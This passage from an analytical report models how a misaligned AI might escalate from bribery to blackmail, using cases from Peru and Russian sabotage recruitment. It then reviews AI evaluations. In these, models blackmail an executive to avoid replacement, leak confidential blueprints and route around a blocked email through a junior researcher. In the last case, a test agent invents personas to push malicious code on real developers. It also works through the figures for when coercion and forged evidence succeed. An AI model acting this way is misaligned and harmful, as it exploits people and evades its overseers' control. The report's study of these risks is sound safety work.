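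Dal Bó and colleagues assume that larger bribes and threats cost more, and that the first small amount of either costs almost nothing. A group that wants to influence an official therefore does best with some of each. It pays the bribe only if the official accepts, and has to carry out the threat only if the official refuses. Some officials always refuse, because they are honest or because somebody is watching them. Threats therefore cost the group something even in this model, since it has to punish these officials and gets nothing in return.

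The model also assumes that officials believe both the bribe and the threat. If the official in the example thought there was only a 50% chance of suffering the £60,000 harm after refusing, the threat would be worth £30,000 and the bribe would have to rise to £70,000. If the official also saw a 30% chance of suffering the harm even after accepting, the threat would be worth only £12,000 and the bribe would have to be £88,000. An AI that is bad at making credible threats therefore has to rely mainly on money.

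In the paper's most dramatic example of a fully credible threat, the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army, demanded in June 2002 that 463 mayors resign and threatened them with kidnapping or murder. Within two months, 222 had resigned and two mayors had been killed. Two killings is a small number compared with everyone the FARC had threatened, but the mayors stood to lose so much that even a small chance was enough to make many resign. They also knew that the FARC had thousands of armed members. The same threat in an email from an unknown sender would presumably have persuaded far fewer of them to leave.

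Besides violence, Dal Bó and colleagues discuss lawsuits and hostile media coverage, which seem closer to what an AI could arrange. Both still depend on other people. A lawsuit, for example, needs a lawyer who takes the case and a judge who doesn't dismiss it.

Later evidence supports the idea that criminal groups switch between bribery and threats. In *Plata y Plomo*, Pulejo and Querubín (2023) found that better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement, but that higher pay also exposed them to more violence from criminal groups. Higher pay makes officials harder to bribe, but it may be a weaker defence where someone can threaten them.

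### How a bribe becomes blackmail material

When the AI reads the councillor's secret in the planning file, it already has compromising information about the clerk, who has taken a bribe.

Sociologists have studied how criminals use such information on one another. *Criminals bond over violent acts*, an article from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, points out that criminals cannot sign enforceable contracts or take a cheating partner to court. One substitute is for each partner to know something that could send the other to prison. In *Codes of the Underworld*, Gambetta compares this information to a hostage. Schelling had earlier described an extreme case in which a kidnapper wants to free a captive but fears that the captive will go to the police. The captive might make a promise of silence believable by confessing to an old crime or committing a new one in front of the kidnapper.

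Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, note that when criminals share compromising information with each other, the state unknowingly enforces their agreements. The police and courts would punish whichever partner the other denounced, so the partners need no enforcers of their own. In their laboratory experiment, participants first earned a label, "dove" or "hawk", according to how cooperatively they behaved. Even students with no criminal background understood that they could use compromising information to make themselves trustworthy, and did so. Evidence from real gangs is harder to get, partly because active mafiosi are poor interview subjects (Washington Monthly, *how violence is a source of trust*, 2013).

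The bond between the clerk and the AI is more lopsided than this, because exposure would hurt the clerk far more than the AI. That increases the AI's power over the clerk, but it also gives the clerk less reason to trust the AI.

The bribe can give the agent leverage worth far more than the bribe itself. In the earlier example, the clerk would accept about £3,600 at a 2% chance of detection, and would lose £150,000 in career earnings and legal penalties if exposed. Suppose the agent now demands a second file for nothing, and the clerk values the extra risk and guilt of supplying it at about £3,500. Complying is then the better choice if refusing carries more than a 2.3% risk of exposure. If the clerk could also be exposed after complying, the chance of exposure after refusing (q) has to exceed the chance after complying (r) by only 2.3 percentage points. Refusing is better only if the clerk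 is nearly certain that cooperating makes no difference.

Threatening to expose a bribe the AI has already paid seems to be the most plausible link between inducement and coercion. The AI needs no violent allies and doesn't have to find an existing secret, because it creates one when it bribes a clerk for something else. But the clerk has to accept that first bribe, and the AI needs evidence that a third party would believe. An anonymous sender with a record of a payment may or may not have such evidence.

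Compromised helpers can be a liability too. *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations* (Hübert and Little, 2021) models a leader who holds kompromat, or compromising material, on subordinates. The threat of releasing it can make subordinates report more honestly, and can even leave both sides better off. But the material may leak by accident, and if people know that an organisation controls its members this way, they will think less of all of them. If the AI exposes a clerk, that clerk can't copy any more files, and other officials may look more closely at whoever sent the evidence.

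### Does coercion defeat itself?

Many people would expect an AI to do better by staying friendly. The *plata o plomo* model shows why threats make enemies. An official who takes £40,000 to do something that costs them £100,000 ends up £60,000 worse off, and so does one who refuses and is punished. Both would have preferred never to hear from the briber, whereas an official who accepts an ordinary bribe thinks the deal is worthwhile.

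Someone in that position can also report the threat. Suppose the councillor could admit to the hidden stake and go to the police at a total cost of £80,000, because an early admission does less damage than exposure. With q at 80%, refusing would cost an expected £160,000. If r is zero, complying costs £50,000 and the councillor gives in, but if r is 0.3, complying costs £110,000 and reporting becomes the best choice. A target who has done nothing wrong would lose even less by reporting.

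Harford cites the American judge Richard Posner's related point that a victim who isn't a criminal can threaten in return to report the blackmailer to the police. Once the secret is out, the victim has nothing left to protect and good reason to report the crime. Harford thinks this may be why blackmail seems rare, though people would also seldom hear about blackmail that works.

Targets and their employers can also protect themselves in advance. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults and a rule at Yale that prevented instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it. A threatener who knows that the target can't comply has nothing to gain from the threat. Officials can also work in pairs that change at random, which makes them harder to bribe or threaten. A town hall could require two people to approve each release of a confidential file.

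The bribed clerk can't easily use Posner's counterthreat, because going to the police means confessing to a crime. If confessing would cost the clerk £60,000 and r is 0.3, supplying the second file is still the better choice, at an expected cost of £48,500. If r is 0.4, the expected cost of supplying the file rises to £63,500, and the clerk would do better to confess. Leniency for people who report themselves lowers the cost of confessing, so it can make the AI's threat fail even if nobody ever catches the AI.

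An AI also has less to fear from the police than a human blackmailer, since one complaint about an anonymous email may never lead them to it. Shavell and Spier's result is another reason to doubt that coercion must collapse, because a victim may keep paying indefinitely when both sides expect the arrangement to continue. An AI could also soften the threat by paying somewhat more than the minimum bribe, to leave the target with less of a grievance.

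An AI that can forge convincing documents and recordings could threaten anybody without discovering a real secret. But if everyone knows that such material is easy to make, people may stop believing the genuine kind, so an AI that circulated many forgeries could reduce the value of its own real secrets. Suppose the councillor is 80% sure that the agent would publish the file if refused, trusts it to stay silent if obeyed, and expects to lose £200,000 if the public believes the story and nothing if it doesn't. The expected loss from refusing is £160,000 if the public is certain to believe the story. If there is only a 30% chance of that, the expected loss falls to £48,000, which is just below the £50,000 cost of complying.

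Dal Bó and colleagues similarly say in a footnote that a legal or media attack on a politician could backfire, because voters may take it as a sign that the politician refused to be corrupted. They add that such attacks still work if there are also genuine accusations and the public can't tell where a particular accusation came from.

The possibility of fabrication weakens a secret less when someone can check whether the secret is true. A journalist who receives the planning file can look up who owns the building company, which would disprove the councillor's denial. Nobody can check a recording of a private conversation this way, so the councillor could plausibly call it a fake. Even innocent people have some reason to fear false accusations, which can do lasting damage before anyone disproves them. But innocent people can report the threat without admitting to anything, so inventing secrets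 would mostly give an AI leverage over the people most likely to resist.

The timing of a threat may matter more than any of this. If threatened helpers are twice as likely to report as willing ones, coercion would be a bad way to build a network from scratch, since doubling the exposure rate in the collapse model cut the chance of success from 29% to 4%. Coercion may be less risky for an AI that already has a network and needs one more decision from one person, because it may not matter if that person reports the threat a month later. It is also less risky if the people who would receive the report fear the AI or depend on it, but an AI that starts with only words has no such protection when it makes its first threat.

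## What happened when people went from persuasion to coercion?

Two well-documented cases come close to the escalation from persuasion to coercion. In Peru in the 1990s, a presidential adviser used bribes, and recordings of those bribes, to control Congress, the courts and most television news. In Europe since 2022, anonymous recruiters on messaging apps have persuaded people they never met to commit arson and plant bombs, and have reportedly threatened some who hesitated. Neither case began with words alone, because the adviser had a government post and the recruiters apparently had government money.

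### An adviser buys a state

The Peruvian army dismissed Vladimiro Montesinos on charges of selling secret documents to the United States, and in the 1980s he worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. In 1990 Alberto Fujimori, a political novice, won the presidency and made Montesinos his adviser and head of the national intelligence service. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) quotes a Peruvian analyst who explained Montesinos's rise by saying that he linked a president who had no political organisation to an army that had lost its prestige. Within a year, retired generals were warning US intelligence officers that the intelligence service was in effect running the state.

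Montesinos first talked his way into a position, which then gave him access to money. The intelligence service's secret budget grew more than fiftyfold in ten years. By 2000 he could spend about $1.1 million of it a month without explaining why, and other government agencies gave him another $750,000 a month in cash. He also took money from state contracts and from partners in illegal businesses.

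McMillan and Zoido used receipts, recordings and testimony to work out what Montesinos paid in bribes between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

| Who took the money | Typical payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000–20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000–10,000 | about $250,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000–1.5 million for the largest | over $3 million |

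Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties and five more to stay in their parties as informants. Because he had two more defectors than he needed, none of them could demand more money by threatening to leave. He usually paid these politicians more than their official salary of about $4,500 a month, although in theory a briber can buy a committee for almost nothing by ensuring that no single vote is decisive. One likely reason for the high payments is that each defector had something to lose by changing parties, whatever the others did.

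This method didn't work on the television channels. If Montesinos bribed every major channel but one, the last could still broadcast the story, so each owner could demand a large bribe. McMillan and Zoido also attribute the high price to the way protests form. People are more likely to protest if they expect others to join them, and when a crime is reported on television, millions of people learn about it and know that others have too. They conclude that television was the strongest check on Montesinos's power, because politicians and judges rely on publicity, which can still work after they have taken bribes.

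The prices are only indirect evidence of importance. Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would have tempted them less, although McMillan and Zoido point out that the channels were deep in debt. The prices also reflect the threats Montesinos believed he faced, and he misjudged at least one channel.

### Why Montesinos filmed himself

No court would have enforced these deals, even though Montesinos had some recipients sign contracts. He paid in monthly instalments, so anyone who broke a promise would lose future income. He also filmed many of the meetings, making sure the camera caught the recipient taking the cash, and told some of them he was filming.

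Montesinos could use the tapes to threaten anyone who turned on him, but he appeared on them too. Releasing one to punish a single disloyal congressman would have hurt him more than the disloyalty did, so that threat wasn't very believable. It was much more believable if he was about to lose everything anyway. This made the tapes especially useful against Fujimori, who could not dismiss Montesinos without risking his own ruin. The tapes probably also helped Montesinos keep track of more than 1,600 people and what each had promised.

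Some of his material was more one-sided. His agents installed hidden cameras in a brothel, and he reportedly used the films to blackmail military officers and others.

When a bribe failed, Montesinos used the powers of the state. Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of the second-largest television channel, later said that he had turned down $19 million for control of its news. In 1997 the channel reported on torture inside the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The government then took away Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship, which the law required channel owners to have, and a cooperative judge handed control to other shareholders. The takeover silenced the channel but led to street protests in Lima, a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives and a case before an international human rights court. Although Montesinos ran death squads, he rejected a suggestion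 to threaten Ivcher's life. He generally seems to have thought that violence against prominent people would do him more harm than good.

### One tape

On 14 September 2000, two opposition congressmen showed journalists a tape of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the tape from his office. Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers, played it repeatedly, and activists set up large screens in the streets for people who couldn't afford the subscription. Montesinos had never bribed Channel N, perhaps because he thought it was too small to matter or because its owners couldn't be bought.

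Montesinos told the owners of the other channels to play the story down and warned them, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you." They soon broadcast the tape anyway. By then they could see that the system might collapse and expose them whatever they did. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Venezuelan authorities arrested Montesinos, and about 1,600 Peruvians faced criminal charges.

In the collapse model, growing influence can protect a network by making each exposure less dangerous. For years this was true in Peru. Montesinos bribed a member of a congressional committee investigating his finances, and honest judges who wanted to report corrupt colleagues had few news outlets to turn to. But while his archive of bribes gave him a hold over the people he had paid, it also meant that a single thief could do enormous damage. It later gave investigators a record of who had taken what.

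Exposure doesn't always bring down a government. In Ukraine, President Leonid Kuchma's government collected evidence of crimes by businesspeople, judges and politicians and used the threat of prosecution to control them. One of Kuchma's bodyguards secretly recorded conversations in the president's office, and an opposition politician released the recordings in 2000. Thousands protested, but Kuchma waited them out and stayed in power. McMillan and Zoido think Fujimori's government fell partly because the economy was weak, the recent election had been blatantly rigged, and Peruvians could watch a bribe change hands instead of only hearing about it.

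### Recruiting saboteurs by phone

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European countries expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers working as diplomats. Western officials say Russia then turned to cheap local recruits, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026). Recruiters find many of them through the messaging app Telegram, often in channels for job seekers.

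The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research foundation, and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a count of incidents linked to Russia. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, in which 172 people took part. About 95% of them had no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and money was the most important motive. Payments often started very small, for simple tasks, and increased as the tasks became more serious. Specialists at a workshop described in *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, said recruiters had offered a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for putting up a camera and as much as $10,000 for a killing.

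In the BBC's *Ukrainian teen saboteurs recruited on Telegram to attack their own country*, "Vlad" (not his real name), who was 17, says he posted that he wanted remote work and got a reply within half an hour. The recruiter first sent him to collect a grenade that wasn't there, and paid him $30 anyway. A few days later, Vlad set fire to a conscription service van. The recruiter had promised $1,500 but paid about $100, and said Vlad would get the rest after planting a bomb in another van, for which he was also promised $2,000. Ukraine's security service was watching and stopped the attack.

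An English court heard a similar case about three fires in May 2025 at property linked to Keir Starmer, the British prime minister. Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian in London, had already done small jobs for a Telegram contact he knew as "EL Money". According to the sentencing remarks in the Central Criminal Court's *R v Lavrynovych & Ors* (2026), he burned a car for this contact, got no money because the filming was poor, and within days set fire to two occupied homes. The judge found that nobody had planned three fires at the outset, and sentenced Lavrynovych to seven years in prison. Prosecutors never said who was behind the account, and Holden's Reuters report quotes the head of London's counter-terrorism police as saying there was no evidence that Russia was.

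Russia's role is much clearer in an arson attack on an east London warehouse that stored aid for Ukraine. According to the judge's remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025), the Wagner Group, a mercenary organisation under Russian state control, ordered the attack. Dylan Earl, a drug dealer in his early twenties, joined a Wagner chat channel in June 2023. By March 2024 he had passed the job to Jake Reeves. Reeves passed it to a friend, who brought in two more men. The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage. Earl's contacts complained that the work was clumsy and apparently refused to pay in full, but Earl and Reeves then planned the kidnapping of a Russian dissident and an attack on his businesses.

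Earl already sympathized with Russia, so this is only partly a case of persuasion by a stranger. But Reeves and the three men he helped bring in took part without knowing why anyone wanted the warehouse burned.

These cases weaken one objection to the escalation sequence, that nobody will break the law for a stranger who can't prove they will pay. Vlad received about $130 in total for an errand and an arson attack. The first $30 probably gave him a reason to believe the later promises. The unpaid balance then gave the recruiter some leverage without further payment, because Vlad could collect it only by doing something worse. At these prices, the few thousand pounds that an AI might raise through persuasion would pay for many such jobs.

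Lavrynovych was so short of money that he couldn't always feed himself properly, and the court accepted that his intellectual ability was low. People in that position can be recruited cheaply to damage things, but they can seldom provide secrets because they rarely have access to confidential files. A town-hall clerk may have that access, but also has a career to protect.

### From payment to threats

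Ukrainian officials say that recruiters turn to blackmail. Vasyl Bohdan, who heads the national police's youth crime prevention department, describes three stages in The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia recruits Ukrainian teens for sabotage, Ukraine races to reach them*. Recruiters are friendly and supportive at first, then ask for something easy, such as photographing a building, and then ask for arson or deliveries of explosives. Recruiters have blackmailed teenagers who hesitated at this last stage by threatening to expose what they had already done. Some recruiters also hacked teenagers' phones to find compromising photographs, according to the newspaper's earlier report, *Ukraine's security service is teaching teenagers how to avoid recruitment*.

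This is the same tactic as threatening to expose a clerk's bribe, except that the teenager risks punishment for collaborating with an enemy in wartime.

There are also reports of violence. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua summarises an investigation in which videos showed children being kicked and made to apologise to the people running a chat group, while others were offered $1,000 to take part in beatings. If this is accurate, the organisers were offering to pay some recruits to frighten others. But the account is second-hand and doesn't show how common this was.

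Lavrynovych said in court that he only went through with the fires because EL Money had threatened him, meadowlakeNOW reported. The judge wrote that Lavrynovych had acted for money, and did not list any threat among the reasons for a shorter sentence. Arson defendants have a reason to say they were forced, so such claims are weak evidence. Ukraine's police and security service also have an interest in warning teenagers that the recruiters are dangerous.

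Some recruiters apparently start with a threat. Ukraine's security service, the SSU (2026), says Russian agents have posed as its officers, sent people forged summonses for invented crimes, and offered to drop the case in return for surveillance, arson or money. The service and the police uncovered dozens of such attempts in 2026. This approach skips most of the escalation sequence, because the recruiter needs neither a bribe nor a real secret and relies instead on the reputation of an institution that can send people to prison. But the bluff fails as soon as the target contacts the real security service. The known attempts are also only the ones the authorities discovered.

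A recruiter with real power over someone can keep threatening them for much longer. Kyiv Post's *Russia Turns to Vulnerable Recruits as Europe Shuts Down Traditional Spy Networks* describes a man who had to choose between informing on Russian exiles and facing up to 15 years in prison on extremism charges. His handlers kept up the pressure for more than two years, mixing holiday greetings with threats.

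Outside Ukraine, money seems to have mattered far more than threats, possibly because recruits are easy to replace. A handler who needs somebody to burn a warehouse can advertise again if the first person refuses. Threatening recruits also makes them more likely to go to the police. Blackmail makes more sense when the handler needs a particular person, or when a recruit already knows too much.

### Who gets caught

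The recruits often end up in prison. Ukraine's security service told the BBC it had identified more than 800 Ukrainians recruited by Russia over two years, 240 of them under 18. Some recruits have died when bombs they were carrying exploded, and the service accuses their handlers of deliberately setting off some of the bombs.

In the London warehouse case, police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire, Reeves eight days later, and by the start of August the three men whom a jury later convicted of carrying out the arson. The people who had ordered the attack remained out of reach, and the judge said that "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture". ICCT found only one incident in its dataset that directly involved officers of the Russian security services. RUSI calls finding the people further up the payment chain the biggest blind spot, because the authorities usually learn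 which accounts a handler used only after an arrest.

The handlers can sometimes be identified. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) studied 145 low-level agents and found that officers usually worked through intermediaries, but that careless security sometimes revealed direct links. Ukrainian officials have publicly named Russian intelligence officers they suspect, but naming an officer in Moscow doesn't bring that officer before a European court.

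Recruiters mostly struggle to find good people. One told an undercover BBC reporter that "finding a reliable person is far more difficult than parting with money." The director of an Estonian security institute called mass recruitment online "trash fishing" because so few attempts succeed, according to The Week's *The secret lives of Russian saboteurs*. Even willing recruits often do the job badly. The man Lavrynovych brought to film the burning car ran away when he realised what was happening.

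Ukraine has also tried to make it harder for recruiters to keep the people they recruit. Its officials visit schools and tell teenagers that it is never too late to go to the police, and that doing so will count in their favour even if someone is blackmailing them. This leniency gives blackmailers less power over them. Bohdan says successful recruitment of children has fallen sharply and young people have reported 74 attempts, though there is no independent measure of the decline.

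### Comparing the two

| | Montesinos | Remote recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Adviser to the president and intelligence chief | Anonymous accounts, apparently backed by a state |
| Source of money | Secret government budgets, contracts and crime | Mostly state funds, as far as anyone knows |
| Hardest step | Buying every important television channel | Finding reliable people |
| Source of compromising information | Films of bribes and sexual encounters | Recruits' earlier crimes, hacked phones, invented charges |
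| What ended or limited it | One stolen tape, shown on television | Arrests, poor work and failed approaches |

Montesinos had a low exposure rate for years, but eventually one exposure brought down his whole network. The recruiters lose people all the time, and each loss does them little harm. In the collapse model, *d* is high for them, but *c*, the chance that one exposure brings down the whole network, is close to zero at the level of the organisers. A single arrest can still bring down a local group, as happened with Earl's friends.

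The cases also differ in how much influence compounded. Montesinos used money to buy judges, the judges helped him control a television channel, and friendly television made it safer to buy politicians. Burning a warehouse, by contrast, does not raise money to burn another. Recruits bring in other recruits, and a recruit's first crime may give the handler a hold over them, but the operation seems to continue because somebody keeps funding it. Schuurman found that handlers had used more than a third of the agents more than once, so some experience accumulates, but there is little sign in these cases that handlers turned it into lasting control over anyone powerful.

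### The cases nobody hears about

We know both stories because something went wrong. Montesinos kept unusually good records, and the public saw some of them only after his bookkeeper stole a tape. An economics journal would not have published a study of an adviser who never got past the first bribe, and it might not have published one of an adviser who died in office with his secrets still hidden.

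Leaving out the failures makes each step look easier than it is. Ukraine's chatbot for reporting Russian recruiters has received 5,000 reports of attempts, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts*. This suggests that many people refused for each one who, like Vlad, agreed. Dividing the 800 identified recruits by 5,000 would not give a success rate, though, because the two numbers cover different groups and periods, and most people who get a suspicious message probably delete it without reporting it.

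Leaving out undiscovered successes has the opposite effect, because it makes exposure look more certain than it is. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified the people responsible. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its latest update, 29 dated from before the period it had been monitoring since its first report. The Moscow Times opinion article *Dismissing Russian Agents as Disposable Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) argues that calling these agents disposable draws attention to the ones who get caught and away from those moving on to more complex work. If that is right, the clumsy young arsonists in court may be a poor guide to the best recruits.

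The sources have their own reasons for what they emphasise. Russia's security service gives an account much like Ukraine's. In October 2026 it announced prison sentences of up to 26 years for 39 people who, it said, had committed arson or planned railway sabotage for Ukrainian handlers. *俄安全局：39名纵火和策划破坏铁路的犯罪分子获刑最高26年* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, says the handlers found them in Telegram groups about quick money and never kept their promises to pay well or help them escape. The accounts may be similar because both countries use the same methods, or because both want potential recruits to think they will be cheated.

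### How far this applies to an AI

Montesinos is a poor model for an AI that begins with only an email account, because his office gave him control over army promotions, tapped telephones, a secret budget and the backing of a government that could take away a man's citizenship. He is a better model for an AI that already advises a leader, reads confidential messages and helps decide where money goes. Such a system could learn who needs what, and it would not need a bookkeeper who might betray it. But it would have to keep the leader's trust for years, and it could not easily protect itself, as Montesinos did, by holding a tape that would destroy the leader. A president who dismissed Montesinos had to fear retaliation, but an AI may be unable to do anything once a company switches it off.

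The remote recruiters are a closer match, because they show that someone can talk strangers into serious crimes by phone. An AI could probably write the messages, and it could hold many more conversations at once than a human recruiter could. It could also become able to do harm without first bribing a clerk or discovering a secret, but it would depend on recruits who are unreliable and often arrested within weeks.

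Still, the recruiters had outside funding and government protection, which a misaligned AI would have to find for itself. The funding let them make hundreds of failed approaches without earning anything back. Because their own government protected them, they could keep operating even if they lost almost every recruit. By contrast, if investigators traced an AI's messages to a company in London or San Francisco, the company would have strong reasons to help the investigators.

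## Which of these steps have AI systems taken?

AI systems have taken several of the same steps as Montesinos and the recruiters of saboteurs. Some did so in a test with invented email, others on the live internet, and at least one outside any test. So far, they have gone furthest along the escalation sequence in the least realistic settings.

### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic tested what 16 leading models from several developers would do with a person's secret. Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that oversaw a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. The emails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to replace Alex with a new system that day. In the main version, the model also had instructions to serve American interests, while the company was moving towards a more global outlook.

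Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model and counted how often the model tried it.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
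| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict, no model blackmailed Johnson. So finding a secret wasn't enough to make the models exploit it. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, which is still high for a model told directly not to do it.

The main objection to the study is that the scenario left the models few other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the rest of the board was unreachable, and that any successor would make the same decision. Anthropic had also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges that mentioning the affair so close to the shutdown may have nudged the models towards using it.

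We therefore can't infer from these rates how often an AI agent in a real office would blackmail somebody. But they show that training had not ruled blackmail out. A decent employee who could keep a job only through blackmail would accept losing it.

The models might also have treated the scenario as fiction. To check this, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. In 21% of 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was real, and it blackmailed Johnson in 55% of those. It blackmailed him in only 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test. This is evidence that the model didn't blackmail Johnson just because it thought the scenario was fictional, although a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what causes its behaviour.

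The experiment doesn't show that the threats would have worked, because nobody in it had to decide whether to give in. Johnson might have shut Alex down before it could tell anyone, or cancelled the shutdown and then carried it out a week later without warning. In some runs, the models gave up their leverage by revealing the affair without making a threat. One emailed Johnson's wife, pretending to be an automated security alert, and another told the whole company.

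Alex also had access to the secret from the start, so the study says little about whether an AI could reach coercion through persuasion.

A second version of the experiment put the models in a position closer to the town-hall clerk's. Someone claiming to work for a rival company that shared the model's goal asked for confidential military blueprints. All 16 models sent them at least some of the time, from 4% of runs for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to every run for three other models. The models had no proof of who was asking, and nobody offered them anything in return. An outsider might therefore be able to get files from an AI clerk without a bribe, just by claiming to support a cause the AI had been told to support.

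### Newer models and better tests

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the Claude 4 models' blackmail to a gap in the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. When a model had to act as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on patterns from the text it first learned from, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

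Kutasov and colleagues then tried several ways of retraining Claude Sonnet 4. Across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, it originally misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training instead on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a person faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice, lowered it to about 1%.

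The last result is the most encouraging because giving advice is very different from the test, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations. Training on near-copies of the test seems to have worked less well. It brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successors.

A model may also score well because it recognises the test. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the safety report published with the model), which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, omitted the full blackmail results because the model so often wrote that it was being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct check on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the internal signals that represent being in a test, the model's blackmail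 rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below Claude Opus 4's 96%, so much of the improvement is probably real, but the 0% result understated the model's tendency to blackmail.

Lynch and colleagues also searched for new kinds of misbehaviour in simulated workplaces, where another AI played the human characters. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant called Atlas at a fictional version of Anthropic. Atlas discovered that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result and raised the problem internally until leadership told it to stop. It later tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

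Atlas then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher. It gave her evidence and explained that a person could pass the information on. It also helped her write an innocent-looking question for researchers at other companies, which she posted. Atlas warned her about the risk to her job and told her it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career.

This looks a lot like recruiting a witting intermediary. Atlas couldn't reach the outside world, so it found someone who could and made it easier for her to act. But Jenny wasn't a real person with a career to lose, and she had approached Atlas several times herself. Many people would also sympathise with what Atlas was trying to do. An AI with a worse cause might have found her harder to persuade, unless it lied about it.

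In another simulation, a user wanted help winning a fellow board member's vote. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found a restricted personnel file about the board member's undisclosed relationship with a former subordinate and drafted a veiled threat based on it. Here the AI was helping a person who wanted leverage. Lynch and colleagues looked for such failures and selected striking examples, so neither case shows how common the behaviour is.

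### An agent that argued with strangers

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to persuade real people to accept malicious code. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, was testing the hacking abilities of seven models at the time, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The institute gave each agent a simulated computer network and a task such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents also took action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

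Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a real software developer's email address used an internet domain that the agent had also encountered in its test environment. The agent mistakenly concluded that the developer's projects were connected to its task. It then researched the people who maintained them, contacted two developers under invented names, and proposed a change containing hidden malicious code to a program called myNetwork.

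Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who was looking for projects to put on his CV, noticed the code and posted a public warning. Reuters (2026) reports that the agent insisted the change was harmless. It then invented a second persona, an engineer in Germany, who agreed with the first and urged the maintainer to accept the code. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He checked his suspicions with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the code. Demir thought he had been arguing with a human until AISI contacted him.

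The agent planned some of this deception. A summary of its reasoning, which Willison (2026) quotes from the institute's technical report, shows that it timed the second person's comment to look like independent feedback. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the attempts failed only because people were vigilant. At one point the agent briefly gained access to an isolated environment where a suspicious outsider was testing its code.

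The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, it also gave them the wrong instructions, which led them to believe the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

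AISI doesn't know whether the agent understood that it was deceiving real people. In its written reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the situation as real and sometimes as part of the test. If it thought the people were fictional, the incident is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real, but it is equally strong evidence of the agent's ability to deceive, since Demir was real and doubted his own correct conclusion.

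Outside experts disagreed about how worrying this was. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, pointed out that developers have enormous financial reasons to stop agents from doing this and still haven't managed it.

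Mitchell's explanation fits the incident fairly well, because human hackers routinely deceive people. It isn't very reassuring, though, because nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone. The agent did so because deception seemed useful for an ordinary task.

Reuters checked Demir's account against archived messages and emails from the time. That makes it hard to believe this case was a publicity stunt by AI developers, though the legal news service Out-Law reports that some commentators questioned whether the summer's incidents were.

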